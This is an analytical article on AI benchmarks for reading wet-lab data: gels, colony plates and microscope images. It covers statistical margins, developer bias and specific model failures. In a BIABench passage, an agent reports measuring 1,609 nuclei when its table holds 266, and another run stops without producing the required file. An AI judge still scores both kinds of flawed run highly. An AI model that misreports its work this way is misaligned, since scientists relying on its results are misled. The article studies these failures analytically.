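When two models have close scores, comparing them task by task makes it easier to tell whether the difference is real. A model that scored 58.7%, eight points below Astra, would have an interval that overlaps Astra's, and a reader couldn't tell from the two averages alone whether the difference was real. With task-by-task scores and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, eight points would be enough to separate them, so these scores are worth publishing along with the averages.

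A model doesn't give the same answer every time, so a second run on the same tasks would produce a slightly different score. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this variation, but not the uncertainty from having only 100 tasks. Suppose the standard deviation of 35 points combines a standard deviation of 30 points from real differences between tasks with one of 18 points from variation between runs. Running every task four times would then reduce the margin of error from 6.9 points to about 6.1, while running four times as many tasks once each would halve it.

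The other source is overlap between tasks. If several come from one experiment, a model that misunderstands it may fail them all. For example, if there were 25 experiments with four tasks each, and scores on tasks from the same experiment had a correlation of 0.3, the margin on one model's average would be about 9.5 points instead of 6.9.

### OpenAI as author and examinee

OpenAI built this test with Ligo and ran its own models on it, which could bias the results in ways that statistical margins don't account for. A company in that position can get a flattering score without cheating, because it decides how to word the prompts, which tools to provide and which draft tasks to drop, often while watching its own models attempt the tasks. It also trains those models, so readers have to trust that it used none of the benchmark's data in training.

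The bias can also work against a company's own models. OpenAI used its leading GPT models to evaluate and harden the problems in GeneBench-Pro, and it suspected that this had made the test unfairly difficult for GPT models. When it tested competitors' models, they at best matched the GPT model that was current at their release and usually did considerably worse. This is some evidence against the suspected bias, though OpenAI ran the comparison itself.

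Hardening can also distort a comparison between two models from the same company. Suppose an old and a new model are equally good, and each solves 120 of 200 draft tasks, with no more overlap than chance would produce. The builders then drop half of the tasks the old model solves. Of the 140 that remain, the old model solves 60, or 43%, and the new model solves about 84, still 60%. The new model appears 17 points better, although the two were equal on the original set. The effect is smaller if the two models tend to fail on the same tasks, as the agents in LabBench did.

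If OpenAI and Ligo dropped or reworked tasks because Sol found them easy, that could explain some of the 22.9 points. It seems unlikely to explain all of them, because different models usually fail on many of the same tasks. A description of how the team chose the tasks, and which models it used to choose them, would settle the question.

There are also some reasons to trust the scores. Some of the experiments came from Ligo, whose researchers need to read such data correctly, and OpenAI published cases in which its best model was wrong. OpenAI released ten GeneBench-Pro questions in full and planned to give 50 to an outside tester, and a similar arrangement would suit BioBasicsBench. No outside group seems to have run BioBasicsBench, and there seem to be no published scores for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

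LabBench is currently the nearest thing to an independent check. Its authors work for Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce tasks of this kind for AI developers, so they have a reason to show that such tasks are hard but no obvious reason to favour OpenAI. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically level at the top, well ahead of Grok 4.7 at 29.6% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 28.2%. This supports the view that Astra is among the best models at working with wet-lab records. It also suggests that Opus 5.5 might do about as well as Astra on BioBasicsBench, which the comparison between Astra and Sol can't show.

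## Where models misread images, controls and experimental context

GPT-6 Astra missed a third of the points on BioBasicsBench, and OpenAI said the model needs to improve at interpreting images, checking controls and using the experimental context. GPT-Rosalind had already done worse with images and files on LifeSciBench, where OpenAI found that its pass rate was 45.1% on text-only tasks and 28.1% on tasks with attached files or web links.

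DeepTech深科技 recounts two of Astra's mistakes. Astra miscounted a plate because it misread the image, and it chose the wrong colony because it drew the wrong conclusion from an image it had read correctly.

### The miscounted plate

People who count colonies by hand often mark each one with a pen on the underside of the dish to avoid counting it twice. If they are unsure whether a pale spot is a colony or a reflection, they tilt the dish to see if the spot moves, as a reflection would. An agent with a single photograph can't tilt the dish, so it has to judge from the spot's shape, shading and position.

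In OpenAI's counting task, Astra overlooked some colonies and also marked empty places as colonies. Its total was about 12% above the reference. That sounds like a modest error, but the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. If a plate has $N$ colonies and the agent misses $m$ of them and adds $f$ false marks, then

$$\text{reported count} = N - m + f$$

and the error in the total depends only on the difference between $f$ and $m$. With invented numbers, a plate with 150 colonies, 10 misses and 28 false marks gives a count of 168, which is 12% too high, although the agent made 38 wrong judgements. With 28 misses and 28 false marks, the count would be exactly right and the agent would have made 56.

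A 12% error in a colony count will rarely change a rough estimate of how many cells took up a plasmid, since chance alone makes a count of 150 uncertain by about 8%. The errors matter more if a robot uses the marks to pick colonies, because one mark in six has no colony under it.

The worst case is a comparison with a nearly empty control plate, because glare and bubbles don't become rarer when there are fewer colonies. Suppose the control plate has 5 colonies and the agent again adds 28 false marks, for a count of 33. The true difference between the plates is thirtyfold, but the agent's counts of 168 and 33 make it about fivefold, so a cloning procedure that worked very well would look mediocre.

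### Controls

An experienced reader looks at the controls on a gel before the samples. If the water lane has a band or the positive control has none, the reader stops there, however good the sample lanes look. Checking in this order helps because people who have already seen the band they hoped for tend to excuse a faint one in the water lane. An agent usually gets the whole image at once with a question about the samples, so it has to check the controls first without being told to.

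DeepTech深科技 gives no example of Astra overlooking a control, but the weakness fits its LabBench results, where it did worse on confounding factors and data quality than on interpreting measurements. Agents also skipped a related check in *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026), which had them analyse microscope images from published studies. A cell biologist reviewed the files from 20 of the runs. In 16 of the 17 runs where the biologist could tell, the agent had not checked for saturated pixels before measuring anything.

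A pixel is saturated when the light exceeds what the camera can record. A 16-bit image stores brightness values up to 65,535, and anything brighter gets the same value. If the brightness should be 40,000 for untreated cells and 120,000 for treated cells, the image will show 65,535 for the treated cells, and a threefold effect will look like a 1.6-fold one. The treated cells just look bright, so nobody would suspect a problem from the picture. One line of code can count the pixels at the maximum value, so the agents could easily have checked for saturation.

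Overlooking a control can waste more work than miscounting a plate because the error often affects every sample. If DNA from an earlier experiment has contaminated the water used for a PCR, all ten samples in a run may show the expected band. An agent that ignores the water-only control lane will report ten successes, and the result will look more convincing because the samples agree. The laboratory may then spend a week growing and testing samples it should have thrown away.

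### The wrong colony

For colony PCR, a technician touches a colony with a pipette tip, streaks the tip across a numbered square on a fresh plate, and dips it into a PCR tube with the same number. The first heating step bursts the cells so the primers can reach the plasmid. A few hours later the products are on a gel, one lane per colony, and the bacteria in the numbered squares are starting to grow. The technician finds a lane with the right band and takes living cells from the matching square.

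DeepTech深科技 reports that in OpenAI's task, Astra correctly distinguished two band patterns but matched them to the wrong experimental identities, so it chose the wrong colony.

DeepTech深科技 doesn't say what the two identities were or how long the fragments were. But this kind of mix-up is easy to make when designs differ as much as these three, whose fragment lengths are invented:

| Design | Band if the gene is missing | Band if the gene is present |
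|---|---|---|
| Primers on either side of an empty insertion site | 300 base pairs | 1,200 base pairs |
| Primers on either side of a placeholder of 1,900 base pairs, which the gene replaces | 2,200 base pairs | 1,200 base pairs |
| One primer inside the gene and one outside it | None | 700 base pairs |

Someone used to the first design expects the longer band to mean success. In the second design, the gene replaces a longer piece of DNA, so the longer band means failure. A control lane with the original plasmid would make this clear by showing a band at 2,200, so a control can also protect against misunderstanding the context.

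Swapping the two patterns is worse than guessing. Suppose that two of eight colonies carry the gene. A random pick is right one time in four, but a reader who has swapped the patterns picks only from the six colonies without the gene. Laboratories often send two or three colonies for sequencing in case one is bad, but this doesn't help here because all of them would lack the gene.

If the lab sequences the plasmid, the mistake typically wastes the two or three days it takes to grow the cells, extract the plasmid and get the sequence back. If the lab skips sequencing, the bacteria go on to the next stage but make none of the new enzyme, so the plate reader shows no activity. A company that tests hundreds of computer-designed enzymes expects most of them to fail, so it could easily discard a good design without suspecting that the design was never tested.

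### Analyses that look sound

Two cases can't show how common such mistakes are. BIABench gives a broader view, although most of its tasks are longer than reading a gel. Pan and colleagues took 16 published studies and reduced each to its raw images, a biologist's request for a measurement, and the study's own result, which they withheld from the agents. A program compares the agent's files with that result and gives an outcome score from 0 to 1. An AI judge reads the agent's code, logs and figures and gives a separate process score for the quality of the method.

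Six agents, all running GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, attempted every task three times. They did well on flat images of ordinary cells. On three such tasks, including cell counting, the top scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, and no agent scored below 0.56. On a task that involved counting bright spots inside cell nuclei in three-dimensional images, no agent scored above 0.05.

Pan and colleagues describe two of the failed runs on that task in detail. The images showed cells with a normal protein or one of two mutant versions, and the study had compared how many spots each version formed. In one run the agent reported measuring 1,609 nuclei, but its table had only 266, and the reference had 2,062. It had merged neighbouring nuclei, and it ranked one mutant above the normal protein, the reverse of the reference order. The agent had saved 27 pictures with its outlines drawn on the cells,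 which would have shown the merging, but it never opened them.

The other run used a standard method and got the order of the three proteins right, but it found an average of 1.2 spots per nucleus in cells with the normal protein, compared with 36 in the reference. The agent set its thresholds once, without checking them against the images, and they excluded the dense clusters that contained most of the spots. The run scored 0.02. A laboratory that needed the count would have been wrong by a factor of thirty, though the score seems harsh if the laboratory only wanted to know which protein forms more spots.

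The AI judge gave these two runs process scores of 0.71 and 0.87. It gave 0.80 to a run on another task in which the agent wrote a good program, said it would continue the analysis, and stopped without producing the required file. Across all runs of the six agents, the correlation between process and outcome scores was only 0.29. The low correlation isn't entirely due to the judge, since a cell biologist's process ratings of 20 runs had a correlation with outcome of about zero. Rubrics that give points for a sensible-looking method can reward an answer that is badly wrong.

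The time an agent took was no better a guide to its score. When an agent's three runs on the same task got different scores, the longest run scored best in 20 of 70 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

### Reading published figures

OpenAI argued for using raw data on the grounds that published images hide the mess of real experiments, but models also do poorly on many published images. For *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,116 chemistry, biology and materials science questions from scientists in those fields. Some use unpublished laboratory data, and others use figures from peer-reviewed papers. The images include gels, microscope pictures and spectra. Reviewers removed or revised any question answerable from the text alone.

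Of the 28 models, Gemini 4 Argon came first with 54.9% and GPT-6 Astra second with 53.7%. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gap is too small to rank one above the other. The models averaged 34.7% on the biology questions, close to their averages in the other two fields. These figures aren't comparable with Astra's 66.7% on BioBasicsBench, because Han and colleagues marked each answer only as right or wrong. They also counted refusals as wrong, which lowered the scores of Claude models on some questions about viruses.

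Han and colleagues designed the questions to test whether a model draws only conclusions the evidence supports, and they conclude that current models can't do this reliably. The scores are only indirect evidence for that, because the grader compares the final answer with a reference. A model could get full credit for a right option it reached through an unjustified leap, or no credit because it misread an axis despite reasoning carefully. Some models also require the images to be shrunk, which can erase a faint band.

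The four science-specialised models in this comparison averaged 25.0%, against 37.3% for the 24 general ones. All four belong to one family, Intern, so the gap may reflect the family more than the value of specialisation. But BIABench had a similar result with different systems. Its general-purpose coding agents had or tied for the best average score on 14 of the 16 tasks, ahead of agents built for biology. Pan and colleagues note that some of the biology agents were designed to work alongside a person, which puts them at a disadvantage when they run alone.

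### Evidence that changes nothing

The agent that never opened its 27 pictures had the evidence against its own result but didn't look at it. An agent can also see such evidence and carry on anyway. DeepTech深科技 reports that in AISLE, where models direct real instruments, Claude retested an old recipe and noticed that the result had changed, but kept mixing data from before and after the change.

These two failures need different remedies. A harness can force an agent to open its check images before it finishes, but an agent that has noticed a conflict needs to work out which of its earlier conclusions no longer hold. In the colony example, if the agent has assumed that long bands mean success and the lane with the original plasmid shows a band at 2,200 base pairs, it has to reverse its reading of all eight colonies rather than just mention the lane in its answer.

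It's less clear how often agents disregard evidence that would have helped them. In *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026), three low-cost language models ran a year of experiments in a simulated greenhouse with four compartments. The agents could take measurements while the crops grew, but they planted in two synchronised batches, so nothing they measured during a season affected what they planted. The measurements didn't improve the results of any method in the study, including the conventional optimisation program that beat the agents, so this isn't a clear case of agents ignoring useful evidence. When other methods reread the evidence the agents had collected, they didn't make significantly better recommendations either. The agents seem to have been held back mainly by their starting point and their choice of experiments.

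The improvement after one-sentence hints in LabBench is more direct evidence that agents overlook useful information, since Reilly and colleagues had given them the relevant records from the start. But an agent given a hint also knows there is something worth finding, so the improvement doesn't show whether it had noticed the evidence and dismissed it or had never looked closely.

### What tools can fix

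Evaluators can check whether an agent's mistake came from misreading an image by giving it a correct written description of the image and asking the question again. For a colony PCR gel, the description would list the bands in each lane. If the agent now picks the right colony, it had misread the gel. If it still picks the wrong one, it reasoned wrongly about the experiment. Astra had already told the two patterns apart in OpenAI's task, so a better view of the gel probably would not have helped it.

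Image tools should help most with counting. An agent can crop a small patch around each of its marks and recheck it at full resolution. On the invented plate of 150 colonies, a perfect check would remove the 28 false marks and leave 140, changing the count from 12% too high to 7% too low. To find the 10 missing colonies, the agent also has to search the unmarked parts of the dish, section by section. If it did only this search, it would count 178, which is 19% too high. Because the errors partly cancel, fixing only one kind can make the total worse, and developers who judge a new tool only by its totals might reject a real improvement.

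Software can also help an agent interpret a gel. A short program can find where the primers match a plasmid sequence and calculate the length of the product. Running it on the plasmid with and without the gene gives the two expected band sizes, so the agent doesn't have to assume that a longer product is better. This only works if the agent has both sequences and uses them, and the program can't determine which colony went into which lane.

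Giving models general tools has made little difference so far. Han and colleagues gave eleven models web search and all but one a code interpreter. The best score rose from 54.9% to 56.1%. The agents in BIABench could write code and install specialist software but still failed the hardest tasks.

Expert instructions also had mixed results. Pan and colleagues gave one agent a detailed protocol instead of the biologist's brief request. With DeepSeek's V4-Flash as the model, the score for tracking bacteria rose from 0.32 to 0.94, but the score for counting cells fell from 0.83 to 0.42, and the average across all tasks hardly changed. The protocols described how to analyse the images, so we can't tell from this result whether more information about the experiment itself, such as a plasmid map or a list of controls, would help an agent read a gel.

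Running the same analysis several times is a cheap safeguard. In BIABench, the scores of identical runs differed by more than 0.2 for 40% of agent-task combinations, and the agents with GPT-5.6 Sol cost between about $0.40 and $5 per run. If three runs give counts of 140, 168 and 210, laboratory staff know to check the plate. Agreement is less informative, because an agent can mistake the same reflection for a colony or make the same wrong assumption about a band in all three runs.

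A technician can check a plate with marked colonies in about a minute, because false marks and unmarked colonies are visible in the picture. If an agent swaps the identities on a neatly labelled gel, the mistake isn't visible in the same way. For gels, the agent should therefore state which band length it thinks indicates success and how it calculated that length, so that the person who designed the experiment can spot the mistake before anyone picks a colony.

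## How it differs from other biology benchmarks

Few biology benchmarks consist mainly of questions about gels, plates and instrument readings. Most test other skills, such as finding a fact in a paper, changing a protocol, running a computer analysis or planning the next experiment. Two of them have nearly the same name. LAB-Bench is a 2024 test from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, and LabBench is the 2026 test from Gamow Labs.

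### LAB-Bench and LABBench2

LAB-Bench had 2,457 multiple-choice questions about practical research skills, including reading figures, finding faults in protocols and planning how to put a gene into a plasmid. Multiple choice makes grading easy, but a model that can't read a figure may still rule out implausible options. FutureHouse published 80% of the questions and kept the rest private. A model that scores much higher on the public questions was probably trained on them.

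Models have since come close to perfect scores on parts of LAB-Bench. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder successor with 1,912 tasks, most of which require the model to write its own answer. The models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench. Newer models would probably do better.

LABBench2 has 101 figure questions, each in three versions. The first gives the model the figure as an image, the second gives it the whole paper as a PDF, and the third gives it only the question, so it has to find the paper itself. Scores fell from each version to the next. Laurent and colleagues were impressed by how well models read a figure they were given, and thought the larger problem was finding the right paper and the right figure in it.

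BioBasicsBench gives the agent the right image, so the agent doesn't have to find it. But a raw gel often lacks the labels of a published figure, so a model could do well on the easiest version of the LABBench2 questions and still misread a gel straight from the lab.

For the 125 protocol questions, experts took a real protocol and introduced an error that would make the experiment fail, such as a wrong incubation temperature. Each question describes the failed result, and the model must identify the error that would cause it. The prompt limits the model to one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several. Unlike a scientist at the bench, the model is told from the start that something went wrong.

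Other LABBench2 tasks cover the planning that comes before a colony plate. The model designs a complete cloning procedure, including the DNA pieces and enzymes, and a program simulates it to check whether it would produce the right plasmid. BioBasicsBench starts later, when the bacteria have grown and someone has to find out whether the cloning worked.

There are also 150 questions about the quality of evidence. Each names a study that a panel of medical experts rejected as evidence on some question, and the model has to give the panel's reason. This is close to judging whether data support a conclusion, except that each question includes the experts' verdict.

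### OpenAI's other tests

LifeSciBench overlaps with BioBasicsBench more than OpenAI's other tests do. It has 750 expert-written tasks, 53% of which require at least one attachment. Liu and colleagues say the attachments can include gel images, microscope images and raw instrument output. The model can reply only once and can't ask for clarification.

GPT-Rosalind's pass rate was 17 points lower on tasks with attached files or links than on text-only ones. OpenAI found a smaller drop for GPT-5.5, from 29.9% to 21.9%. Neither drop isolates how well a model reads images, because the attachments also include spreadsheets, PDFs and DNA sequences, and the text-only questions are different and may be easier.

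Liu and colleagues print one task in full, which shows how points are awarded. The model gets measurements of gene activity at many spots on a slice of cervical tumour. It has to sort the spots into four groups, name the main cell type in each, and recommend one or two targeted drugs. Of the rubric's 76 points, 30 are for the groups, 21 for possible drug targets and their statistics, and 25 for the recommendation. An answer that omits the recommendation but gets everything else right earns 67%, just below the 70% pass mark.

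GeneBench-Pro gives the agent simulated data to analyse and no laboratory images. According to the paper *GeneBench-Pro*, each problem has several points at which a plausible wrong choice changes the rest of the analysis. OpenAI checks that these choices lead to wrong answers, which it can do because it knows how the data were simulated. Nobody knows that much about a real gel, and even the person who ran it may have missed the flaw that matters.

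Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, an outside reviewer, thought that most of the agents failed on discrepancies in the data, such as swapped ancestry labels. "They aren't cautious enough about data issues," Flagel said. This resembles Astra's weakness with controls, although the data are very different. OpenAI has named Artificial Analysis as the outside tester for 50 of the problems.

MedChemBench, which appeared two weeks after BioBasicsBench, covers drug chemistry. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes it as a test of reading molecular structures, interpreting experimental results and choosing which compounds to test next. 界面's short news report *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026) adds that models were strong at reconstructing structures and explaining the evidence, but weaker at choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties.

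### Changing protocols and repeating whole studies

Scientists rarely follow a published protocol exactly, because they have a different instrument, less sample or another kind of cell. One change can require others. For example, extra detergent may help to burst the cells but interfere with a later measurement of their protein content. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) turned 149 such changes into tasks by comparing published protocols with the versions that scientists had actually made. The researchers work at Benchling, whose software many laboratories use for their records.

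The model gets the published protocol and a question in a scientist's words, can search the web, and writes a free-text answer. An AI grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, scores each point of a weighted rubric as 0, 1 or 2. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the points on average, and the other eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, earned 34.1% to 47.1%. Choosing the best of ten answers to each question would raise Opus 5's average to about 75%, but a scientist would have to know which answer was best.

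The tasks include 29 on troubleshooting and 35 on interpreting measurements and results. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did comparatively well when they had to reason from evidence to a conclusion, and worse when the answer depended on expert intuition about the most likely cause or the best approach. The reviewers kept only highly rated tasks, and the selection favoured difficult ones, so the scores may understate how well models handle the small adjustments that laboratories make every day.

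*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) has much longer tasks. It gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies and asked them to recreate 138 of the studies' data files, such as tables of which genes were more active in treated cells. A program compares each recreated file with the original. The raw data is mostly sequencing data and averages 67 gigabytes per study. An attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average.

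GPT-5.6 Sol did best. On average, it reproduced 48% of a task's files closely enough to keep their main scientific meaning. Across all 13 models, the average fell to about 10% on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of data. The worst attempts often ended early or got stuck repeating a failed step. Agents also had to follow a prescribed method, because a different but valid one might produce a file that the program would mark as wrong. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore can't measure whether an agent knows which analyses are worth doing.

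### Why the percentages can't be ranked

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% on BixBench3, 43.8% on BioBasicsBench and 28.7% on GeneBench-Pro. These scores can't be compared directly, because the BixBench3 score is a share of files, the BioBasicsBench score is a share of rubric points, and the GeneBench-Pro score is a share of problems with the right final answer. The tasks also differ in difficulty. The scores therefore don't show that Sol is better at repeating whole studies than at reading everyday lab data.

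GPT-Rosalind averaged 57.6% on LifeSciBench, far above its pass rate of 36.1%. The average is more comparable than the pass rate to Astra's 66.7% on BioBasicsBench, but the two models answered different questions under different rubrics, so these scores don't establish which model is better.

| Test | What the agent gets | What it must produce | How it is graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBasicsBench | Raw images and instrument readings | A reading or a judgement about the evidence | Share of available points |
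| LABBench2 | A question, sometimes with a figure, paper or sequence file | A short answer or a design | Share of correct answers |
| LifeSciBench | A scientist's request, often with files | One free-text reply | Rubric points, or share of tasks that reach 70% |
| GeneBench-Pro | Simulated data with little guidance | The result of an analysis | Program checks it against the known answer |
| BenchBench-Protocol | A published protocol and a question | A written answer with reasons | Weighted rubric and an AI grader |
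| BixBench3 | A study's raw data and prescribed methods | The study's data files | Program checks them against the originals |
| LabBench | A laboratory's records up to a decision | A commitment to the next step | 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task |

The ranking of models can also change between benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 beat Sol by at least 12 points on BenchBench-Protocol but scored 41% to Sol's 48% on BixBench3, partly because it put some files in the wrong format on three studies. A laboratory choosing a model should therefore look at the test closest to its own work and ignore the headline scores from the others.

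The grading methods differ because much real laboratory work has no single correct answer that a program could check easily and consistently. *K-Bench* (2026) is based on real requests that scientists made to AI agents, which keeps it close to real work but leaves it without a clean answer key. GeneBench-Pro has a clean key but does not use real data.

### Choosing the next experiment

Gamow Labs' LabBench requires an agent to commit to a laboratory's next step. GPT-6 Astra (40.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (40.5%) were effectively tied on it.

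Reilly and colleagues also sorted the criteria by what the agent had to do to meet them. Taken together, the five agents met 47% of the criteria about identifying something, such as what a measurement represents. They met 38% of those about reconstructing or explaining an analysis, and 21% of those about choosing, committing or ranking. Thirteen criteria were about which experiment should come first, and no agent met any of them.

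Reilly and colleagues conclude that agents are excellent at interpreting earlier experiments but poor at choosing the next one. The contrast is large, though "excellent" seems too strong for 47%.

Its size depends on few tasks, though. Only 61 of the 406 criteria belong to tasks that the builders class as design tasks. Each task has 20 to 22 criteria, so there are three design tasks, alongside 13 analysis tasks and four review tasks. Some of the analysis and review tasks must also include criteria about experimental design, because there are 70 such criteria. Still, the 13 criteria about which experiment comes first could easily depend on a few decisions, so an agent could miss several of them by making one bad decision.

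A low score on choices doesn't necessarily mean that agents are bad at choosing, because a choice usually depends on several earlier readings. If a choice needed two correct identifications, each with an independent 47% chance of success, an agent that always chose well once it had both would still succeed only 22% of the time. This is almost exactly the rate at which the agents met the choice criteria.

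One of the drug-response tasks suggests that the agents' errors don't all come from misreading data. The records covered four compounds that kill cells. Within 15 minutes, one of them strongly activated NF-κB, a protein that controls genes involved in stress and inflammation. This activation could have killed the cells, or it could have been an unrelated side effect. An obvious test is to block NF-κB and see whether the cells still die. Four of the five agents proposed an experiment to test NF-κB's role but ranked it second, while the laboratory's answer ranked it first.

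The order of the two experiments hardly matters if a laboratory can run both in the same week, and a low score then exaggerates the problem. It matters more if each takes a month and there are only enough cells for one, because a wrong choice means spending the month on the less informative experiment.

### What the one-sentence hints showed

The NF-κB task was one of five that Reilly and colleagues gave Astra again with a hint. For this task, the hint was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Astra then made the right main decision, and its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. It made the right main decision on all five tasks, and its average score on them rose from about 33% to 64%.

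The hints contained no new biology and didn't state the answers, so the tasks weren't impossible. This is useful to know about any benchmark with low scores, because a capable model can score badly under a bad rubric.

Reilly and colleagues ran each hinted task only once and don't report any repeats without the hint. Some of the decisions might have come out right on a second attempt even without it, but luck is unlikely to explain all five. If Astra had a 20% chance of getting each decision right on a repeat without the hint, it would get all five right about once in 3,000 tries.

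A more serious limitation is that the people who wrote the hints knew the answers. Deciding which evidence deserves attention is a large part of choosing an experiment, and with the hint, Astra didn't have to do it. The advice about causes and bystanders is at least general enough that a supervisor could give it to every new student. The advice in the DNA-sequencing task, to judge the whole size distribution of each trace, is more specific, and someone would have to know that the traces were the problem to give it.

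A good follow-up would be to write one page of general advice without looking at the tasks, then give it to an agent for all 20. If scores rose as much as they did with the hints, laboratories could fix much of the problem with a standing instruction. If they didn't, agents would still need a person to point out what matters in each case.

### How this fits with BioBasicsBench

Astra's results on the two tests are compatible. It met about 49% of LabBench's criteria outside experimental design, but only about 3% of the 70 criteria on experimental design, which lowered its overall score to 40.8%. BioBasicsBench mainly tests reading data and judging evidence, which are closer to the skills covered by the other 336 LabBench criteria. The gap between Astra's 49% on those criteria and its 66.7% on BioBasicsBench is hard to interpret because the tests have different tasks and rubrics, and Gamow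 Labs reworked any task that a solver found trivial.

Some tasks in BioBasicsBench require a choice, such as which colony to pick. But once the agent knows which band means success, it can usually choose from the gel alone. To choose the next experiment, it also has to consider what each possible result would rule out, how long the work would take and how much material it would use. Astra picked the wrong colony because it misidentified the bands, so that mistake is little evidence of how well it would choose between experiments.

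A similar pattern appears in MedChemBench, where models explained evidence better than they selected compounds, and in BenchBench-Protocol, where they struggled to find the best approach. LifeSciBench doesn't clearly fit this pattern. GPT-Rosalind passed 30.3% of its analysis tasks and 30.7% of its tasks on design, optimisation and prediction. Analysis there can involve long calculations on large files, which may be as hard as designing an experiment. These results suggest that agents are better at explaining what a result means than at choosing what to do about it, but that demanding analysis can be as difficult as either.

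Higher scores on BioBasicsBench may bring smaller improvements in experimental planning. Suppose an agent reads the evidence correctly 65% of the time, chooses a good next experiment after 20% of its correct readings, and never chooses well after a misreading. It succeeds in 13% of cases, and raising its reading accuracy to 90% increases that only to 18%. The same improvement in reading helps much more when a scientist chooses the next experiment. If the scientist chooses well after 80% of correct readings and never after a misreading, success rises from 52% to 72%.

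OpenAI could also try a similar hint in BioBasicsBench by adding the sentence "check the control lanes before reading the samples" to every gel task, including those with sound controls, and running Astra again. If the score rose, that would mean Astra had known how to use controls but had not looked at them. The hint would not help with the colony plate, where Astra had trouble seeing what was there.

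### What BioBasicsBench adds and leaves out

BioBasicsBench tests an ordinary part of laboratory work that the other benchmarks either skip or combine with many other tasks, which makes an agent's failures easier to interpret. An agent can fail a BixBench3 task because it runs out of time, misconfigures a program or stops early, and the low score then doesn't measure whether it understood the biology. An agent that picks the wrong colony from a single gel in BioBasicsBench has probably misread the bands or misunderstood the experiment.

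The most similar benchmark is *LabOPBench* (2026), for which 22 people with laboratory experience wrote open-ended questions based on real laboratory materials. *LabOPBench* tested eight models that can handle both images and text. The models repeatedly misinterpreted important observations or proposed explanations and actions that didn't suit the experiment. OpenAI makes similar criticisms of how Astra uses images and experimental context, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to Ligo's data.

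A human score would make BioBasicsBench more informative, but DeepTech深科技 reports none. Astra's 66.7% would be far behind experienced technicians if they earned 95% of the points, but close to them if they earned only 75% because many of the images are ambiguous. The people tested would need to be chosen carefully. FutureHouse warned that the human scores for LAB-Bench might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists.

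BioBasicsBench also leaves out most of what happens before and after the data arrive. An agent doesn't have to find papers, adapt a protocol or plan a series of experiments.

*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) offers a partial remedy that requires no new bench work. An agent designs an experiment and sends the request to a "twin" of a real laboratory, which returns a reading. The twin is made from the laboratory's raw records, calculators based on those records, and another AI agent. In a similar setup for colony PCR, an agent unsure which band meant success could request a lane with the original plasmid and then revise its choice. The twin's accuracy is limited by its records and calculators, and it may give a poor answer to a request unlike anything the laboratory tried.

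## Whether skill at reading data carries over to real experiments

Agents struggle even in a simulated laboratory, where pipettes can't jam and samples can't run out. The strongest model in *TwinLab-Bench* averaged less than 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without a test that could have ruled out the alternatives. It also lost points on decisions it had fully specified before the run, so vague planning can't explain all of its losses.

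OpenAI says that agents must interpret everyday wet-lab evidence reliably to contribute to biological research. The improvements it asked for after Astra's test all concern interpretation. An agent that improved in these ways would still have to choose experiments, stay within a budget and cope with imperfect equipment. Researchers have studied models in real experiments by letting them direct laboratory robots and by giving people at the bench a chatbot to consult.

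### Why a live experiment is harder to test

Two models that read the same photograph get the same question, but in a live experiment each model's choices determine what data it gets next. If one model starts by raising the temperature of a reaction and another by adding more enzyme, they have different results to interpret in the second round. An evaluator can compare their final results, but those depend partly on luck, so each model has to go through the whole experiment several times. In LabBench, Reilly and colleagues also found that agents were weakest at choosing the next step.

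Repeating an experiment takes time and money, and a biomedical test often settles only part of the question, as Zitnik notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). A failed experiment also has more possible causes than a misread image. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats the quality of a proposal, its execution and the physical validation of the result separately. One of its examples is Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposed drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia. Expert scientists decided which experiments to prioritise, and the tests used cell lines. The results are evidence about the drugs, but they don't show that the software could have run the experiments. A good proposal can also look bad if a robot dispenses half the intended volume.

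Mistakes can also do more damage. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command to a physical laboratory can break equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard. Google's prototype, the one with the myoglobin screen, has software to prevent this. According to 张, the software keeps an up-to-date digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before the robot gets a command, the software checks that the command won't make it crash a needle, draw up air or use the wrong container. People still review the plans and supervise the robot.

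### AISLE's experiments on real instruments

AISLE, the largest test of models in physical laboratories, appeared on 8 November 2026, two days after BioBasicsBench. DeepTech深科技 reports that the University of New South Wales, the National University of Singapore, EPFL and the University of California, Berkeley led the work. The team connected seven models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to two automated laboratories. A model submitted a recipe, the equipment mixed and measured it, and the model used the measurement to choose its next recipe.

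The models ran 4,079 real experiments, which took 46,626 minutes of instrument time, or about 11 minutes each. The team made this possible by choosing fast, cheap solution chemistry, such as mixing coloured liquids and adjusting acidity. If each experiment had taken three days, as a simple cloning experiment can, running them one after another would have taken more than 33 years. AISLE tests whether models can handle real measurements, but so far it has little to do with living cells.

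| AISLE task | Result |
|---|---|
| Match a colour with four ingredients, Sydney | 3 of 54 runs met the strict standard |
| Match a colour with four ingredients, Singapore | 15 runs met the strict standard |
| Match a recipe target with eight ingredients | 0 of 54 runs met the strict standard |
| Dispense measured amounts of resin | Success fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resin got thicker |
| Work out acidity constants from spectra | Best model 12 of 18, worst 2 of 18 |
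| Return to the target after a hidden pipetting fault | 12 of 20 runs |
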